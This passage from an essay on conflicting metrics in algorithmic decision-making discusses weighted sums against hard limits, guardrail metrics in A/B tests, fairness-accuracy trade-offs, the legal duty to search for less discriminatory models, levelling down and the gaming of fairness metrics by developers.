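The department buys A if the limit, h, is 8 or more, B if h is at least 3 but below 8, and C if h is at least 2 but below 3. A limit below 2 rules out all three. A weighted sum would still pick one of them, unless the department also scored the option of having no model.

Tightening a limit slightly can sacrifice many correct classifications for a small reduction in harm. Moving it from 3 to 2.9, for example, loses 30 correct classifications to spare one family, which nobody may have intended. A limit also gives a vendor no reason to reduce harm any further once the system meets it. But with a weighted sum, enough extra accuracy can make up for any amount of harm, so a limit is better for harms that the department is not willing to accept in exchange for accuracy. If the department plans to process far more claims,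 it should limit the total number of families harmed instead of the rate.

Some compromise models can be chosen only by setting a limit, not by weighting the metrics. If the vendor adds a model with 91% accuracy and 2.4 families in arrears, either B or C will score higher than it at any weight, but a limit of 2.5 families in arrears would select the new model.

Organisations can use both methods at once. Nokhiz and colleagues propose minimising

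the organisation's own costs + γ × harm to outsiders − δ × benefits to outsiders

subject to limits on resources, and adjusting the weights as the effects on outsiders become clearer. They also discuss ways for a regulator to step in. A tax on each harm works like a weight, and a cap on total harm works like a limit. In both cases, somebody other than the organisation doing the optimising chooses the number.

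### Vetoes in live experiments

Online companies can also add a veto measure, which engineers often call a guardrail metric, to their A/B tests. It blocks a launch if a harm gets worse, however much the main metric improves. How well this works depends on whether someone has to prove that the harm got worse to block a launch, or that it didn't to allow one.

Suppose a company tries a new version of its product on 5,000 users and keeps another 5,000 on the old one. It records 25 harms with the new version and 15 with the old. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11), so a company that vetoes only proven increases would go ahead. A stricter rule allows a launch only if

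upper end of the confidence interval for the increase in harm < m

where m is the largest increase the company would accept. Here the interval runs from a decrease of 0.5 harms per 1,000 users to an increase of 4.5. If m is 1, the rule blocks the launch. The MASAI screening trial used the same logic for interval cancers.

Under the stricter rule, the company would need about 47,000 users in each group to give a new version that is exactly as safe as the old one an 80% chance of passing. A test that large is easy for a company with a popular chatbot but not for a small firm.

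A company can also have too many vetoes. If it has 20 unrelated veto measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, together they will block about 64% of harmless launches. Staff would probably get used to overruling them. Harm can also increase gradually if each test compares a new version only with the last one. Ten launches that each add 0.5 harms per 1,000 users might all pass, yet together raise the rate from 3 to 8. Comparing every version with the same early one would reveal the increase.

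### Whether fairness costs accuracy

The longest-running dispute about conflicting metrics concerns fairness between groups. Many people believe that making a model fairer must make it less accurate. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025), an unedited conference draft, finds this belief in computer science, management, psychology and law, and in a Google white paper and a call for research from the US defence agency DARPA.

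Cofone argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. One reason is that several definitions of fairness are about accuracy, such as the requirement that a model make each type of error equally often in every group. Another is that a fairer model may score worse only because the label it is scored against is biased, as with the hospital algorithm that predicted costs.

The argument from definitions is weak because error rates can be equal and still high. The argument about labels is strong, but it applies only when the label is flawed. Suppose that 60 out of 100 men and 40 out of 100 women would repay a loan, and a perfect model approves exactly those people. To approve 50 of each, the lender has to refuse ten men who would have repaid and lend to ten women who would not, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 90%.

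But real models make mistakes, and there is usually more than one way to distribute them. Suppose now that 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women would repay.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Wrong decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60, of whom 10 default | 40, of whom none default | 20 | 90% |
| Second model | 50, of whom 5 default | 50, of whom 5 default | 20 | 90% |

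The second model removes the gap in approvals without reducing accuracy. The lender still has ten defaults and still turns away ten people who would have repaid. But the change leaves some creditworthy men worse off. The first model refused ten creditworthy women and no creditworthy men, while the second refuses five of each.

When many models are equally accurate, researchers call this multiplicity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes models that reach their predictions in different ways from models that make conflicting predictions about the same people. The choice between models can change who gets a loan only if their predictions conflict.

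Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups almost always exists, although the reduction may be small if the original model makes few errors. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove that models with smaller gaps exist in most reasonable settings, but that searching for one without losing performance is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. They argue that this is unlikely to matter much in practice. When they randomly generated alternative models using real data, some had smaller gaps on new cases, sometimes without performing worse.

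### A duty to look for better models

If better models are often available, the law could require companies to look for them. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. If the person suing shows that the effects are unequal, the company can defend the practice as necessary for its business. The person suing can still win by identifying an alternative that meets the same need with less unequal effects.

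Black and colleagues think the company's defence should have to include evidence that it made a reasonable search for equally accurate but less discriminatory models. A rejected applicant has neither the data nor the models to conduct that search. Developers already try many versions of a model to find the most accurate one, and comparing approval gaps at the same time would add little to the cost. It also makes little sense to call a model necessary if an equally accurate and less discriminatory one is available.

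Their main example is Upstart, a lender that uses machine learning to assess applicants. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found that it approved Black applicants significantly less often than White ones. The monitor then tried different combinations of inputs and settings, and found several models with smaller gaps whose performance differed from that of Upstart's model by no more than the margin of uncertainty in Upstart's own metric. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, arguing that it "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The work took almost two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

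The case shows that a fairly limited search can succeed with a real lending model, and that companies and their critics can disagree about what counts as equal accuracy. The wider the margin of uncertainty, the more models count as equal, and a large lender could lose a significant amount of money on a difference too small for the test to confirm.

The legal basis for such a duty has since weakened in lending. A federal rule effective from 21 July 2026 states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). Two organisations sued over the lending rule on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

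By contrast, New Jersey's rules explicitly name automated decision tools as a possible source of liability, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate Impact Rules* (2025). The state also dropped a draft requirement that an alternative be "equally effective", the National Law Review reports, so a company there might have to accept a somewhat less accurate model.

### When one kind of fairness costs another

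Searching helps only until a system reaches the Pareto frontier, where improving one metric means worsening another. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, imagine a court choosing between three tools that predict whether defendants would be dangerous if released before trial. The first is fairly accurate but more likely to overstate the risk for Black and male defendants. The second has no such bias but makes slightly more errors in every group. The third is as accurate as the first and as unbiased as the second, but needs more sensitive personal data.

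Bambauer and Zarsky complain that governments demand accuracy, privacy, transparency and freedom from bias without ranking them, so critics can find fault with any choice. Where the law sets no priorities, they propose that almost any conscientious trade-off should count as "fair enough", as long as the system is not needlessly bad in any respect. They also advise organisations to ask first whether they need to rank people at all. If predictions are very poor, a lottery or a queue may be better.

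This is more compatible with a duty to search than it may seem. Bambauer and Zarsky accept that some biased systems, including the hospital algorithm, could probably be fixed without making them worse in other ways. A court can hardly know whether a tool is needlessly biased unless somebody has looked for a better one. But they are right that a search cannot settle everything. Anyone who tracks only accuracy and bias would see the tool that needs more personal data as an improvement with no drawbacks.

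A weakness of their standard is that it lets developers decide how heavily to weigh harms against a system's benefits, even though other people bear those harms. A company could conscientiously decide that wrongly detaining a defendant matters very little.

### Equality by making people worse off

Adding a fairness metric can cause harm. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than White patients. Suppose that 100 patients in each group will develop cancer.

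| | White patients flagged | Black patients flagged | Gap | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 80 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| More Black patients flagged | 80 | 70 | 10 | 50 |
| Rates made equal | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |

(The numbers are illustrative.)

The first change finds ten more cancers but causes some false alarms. The second closes the remaining gap by missing ten more cancers among White patients, which helps nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down. After both changes, the fairness score is perfect, but the system misses as many cancers as it did at the start.

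When software must maximise accuracy while making two groups' rates equal, it changes the predictions that the model is least confident about. Many of these were wrong anyway, so changing them loses the least accuracy. The software changes such predictions in both groups, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. Raising only the lower rate would mean changing more confident predictions and losing more accuracy.

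Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They also cite research on image recognition in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap between groups by lowering the average detection rate in every group. Developers can easily overlook these losses because fairness reports tend to give only the gap, not each group's rate.

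They propose replacing the requirement of equal rates with a minimum rate for every group. For example, the system might have to flag at least 80% of future cancers among both Black and White patients. This would produce more false alarms, so it works best where there is enough capacity to follow them up. If a hospital can scan only a fixed number of people, flagging more patients in one group means scanning fewer in the other. The better-served group's loss then helps patients in the other group, so the objection to levelling down no longer applies.

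### Gaming the new metric

Developers can also satisfy a fairness metric without making a system fairer. Laufer and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd lending rule that approves everyone in the old records who repaid and every new applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no gap between groups among the new applicants. No sensible court would accept it, but ordinary models can also get perfect scores by memorising their training data, and there is no clear line between those models and the absurd rule.

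A subtler problem, which researchers call D-hacking, can arise by accident. Suppose a lender tests 100 models that all have a true gap in approval rates of 10 percentage points. With about 550 applicants in each group, chance typically moves the measured gap up or down by about 3 points. If these errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will be only about 2.5 points. On new applicants, that model's gap will be about 10 points again. Models tested on the same people tend to have similar errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

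A duty to search could make this worse, because companies would try more models. Black and colleagues therefore recommend checking the chosen model on data that wasn't used to choose it. Such data may not exist in a lawsuit, so Laufer and colleagues want courts to judge whether an alternative is likely to work on new cases, partly by comparing its complexity with the original's.

Organisations can also change what gets recorded. If the benefits department judged its tool by the number of complaints, it could lower that number by making it harder to complain, for example by leaving a phone number off its letters, as staff did in the Robodebt scheme.

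Even a limit followed in good faith can move harm elsewhere. To reduce rent arrears, the department might check more claimants who live with relatives and pay no rent. Those who lost money might then go without heating, which the metric would not measure. Adding rent arrears to the objective protects against arrears, but the theorem on omitted attributes still applies to everything left out that trades off against the score. Rent arrears may also be a poor measure of hardship, since some families skip meals to pay the rent.

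### Who sets the exchange rate

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that auditors should look beyond a system's scores. Under their "power test", auditors would ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors and who can contest a decision. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that without these questions, audits can lead to "bias laundering", in which a political choice becomes a technical target, passes an audit and gains public authority from having passed. They would count the burdens a system shifts onto applicants, such as delays and paperwork, as part of its performance. They also want the people affected to have a say in the objective before a system is introduced.

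One could reply that these are political questions. An auditor can count the families who fall behind on their rent, but has no special authority to decide how many wrong classifications are as bad as one family falling behind. If auditors approved objectives as well as scores, they might even make bias laundering worse, because a contested choice would come with an expert's approval. On this view, ministers or legislators should set the priorities and answer for them to voters.

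That is a good reason not to let auditors choose the weight, but much of the power test concerns facts they can check. They can find out who picked the objective, which alternatives that person considered, and whether the department could replace the vendor without losing its data. They can also check whether a claimant who challenges a flag reaches an official with the power to correct it, and how long this takes.

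Measurement can also narrow the political disagreement. In the example with three models, anyone who thinks that one family in arrears is as bad as between four and 30 wrong classifications should choose model B. A minister who says five and a claimants' group that says 25 can therefore agree on model B without settling their difference. An auditor could publish the two thresholds, and if the department bought model A anyway, the public could see that it had treated one family in arrears as no worse than four wrong classifications.
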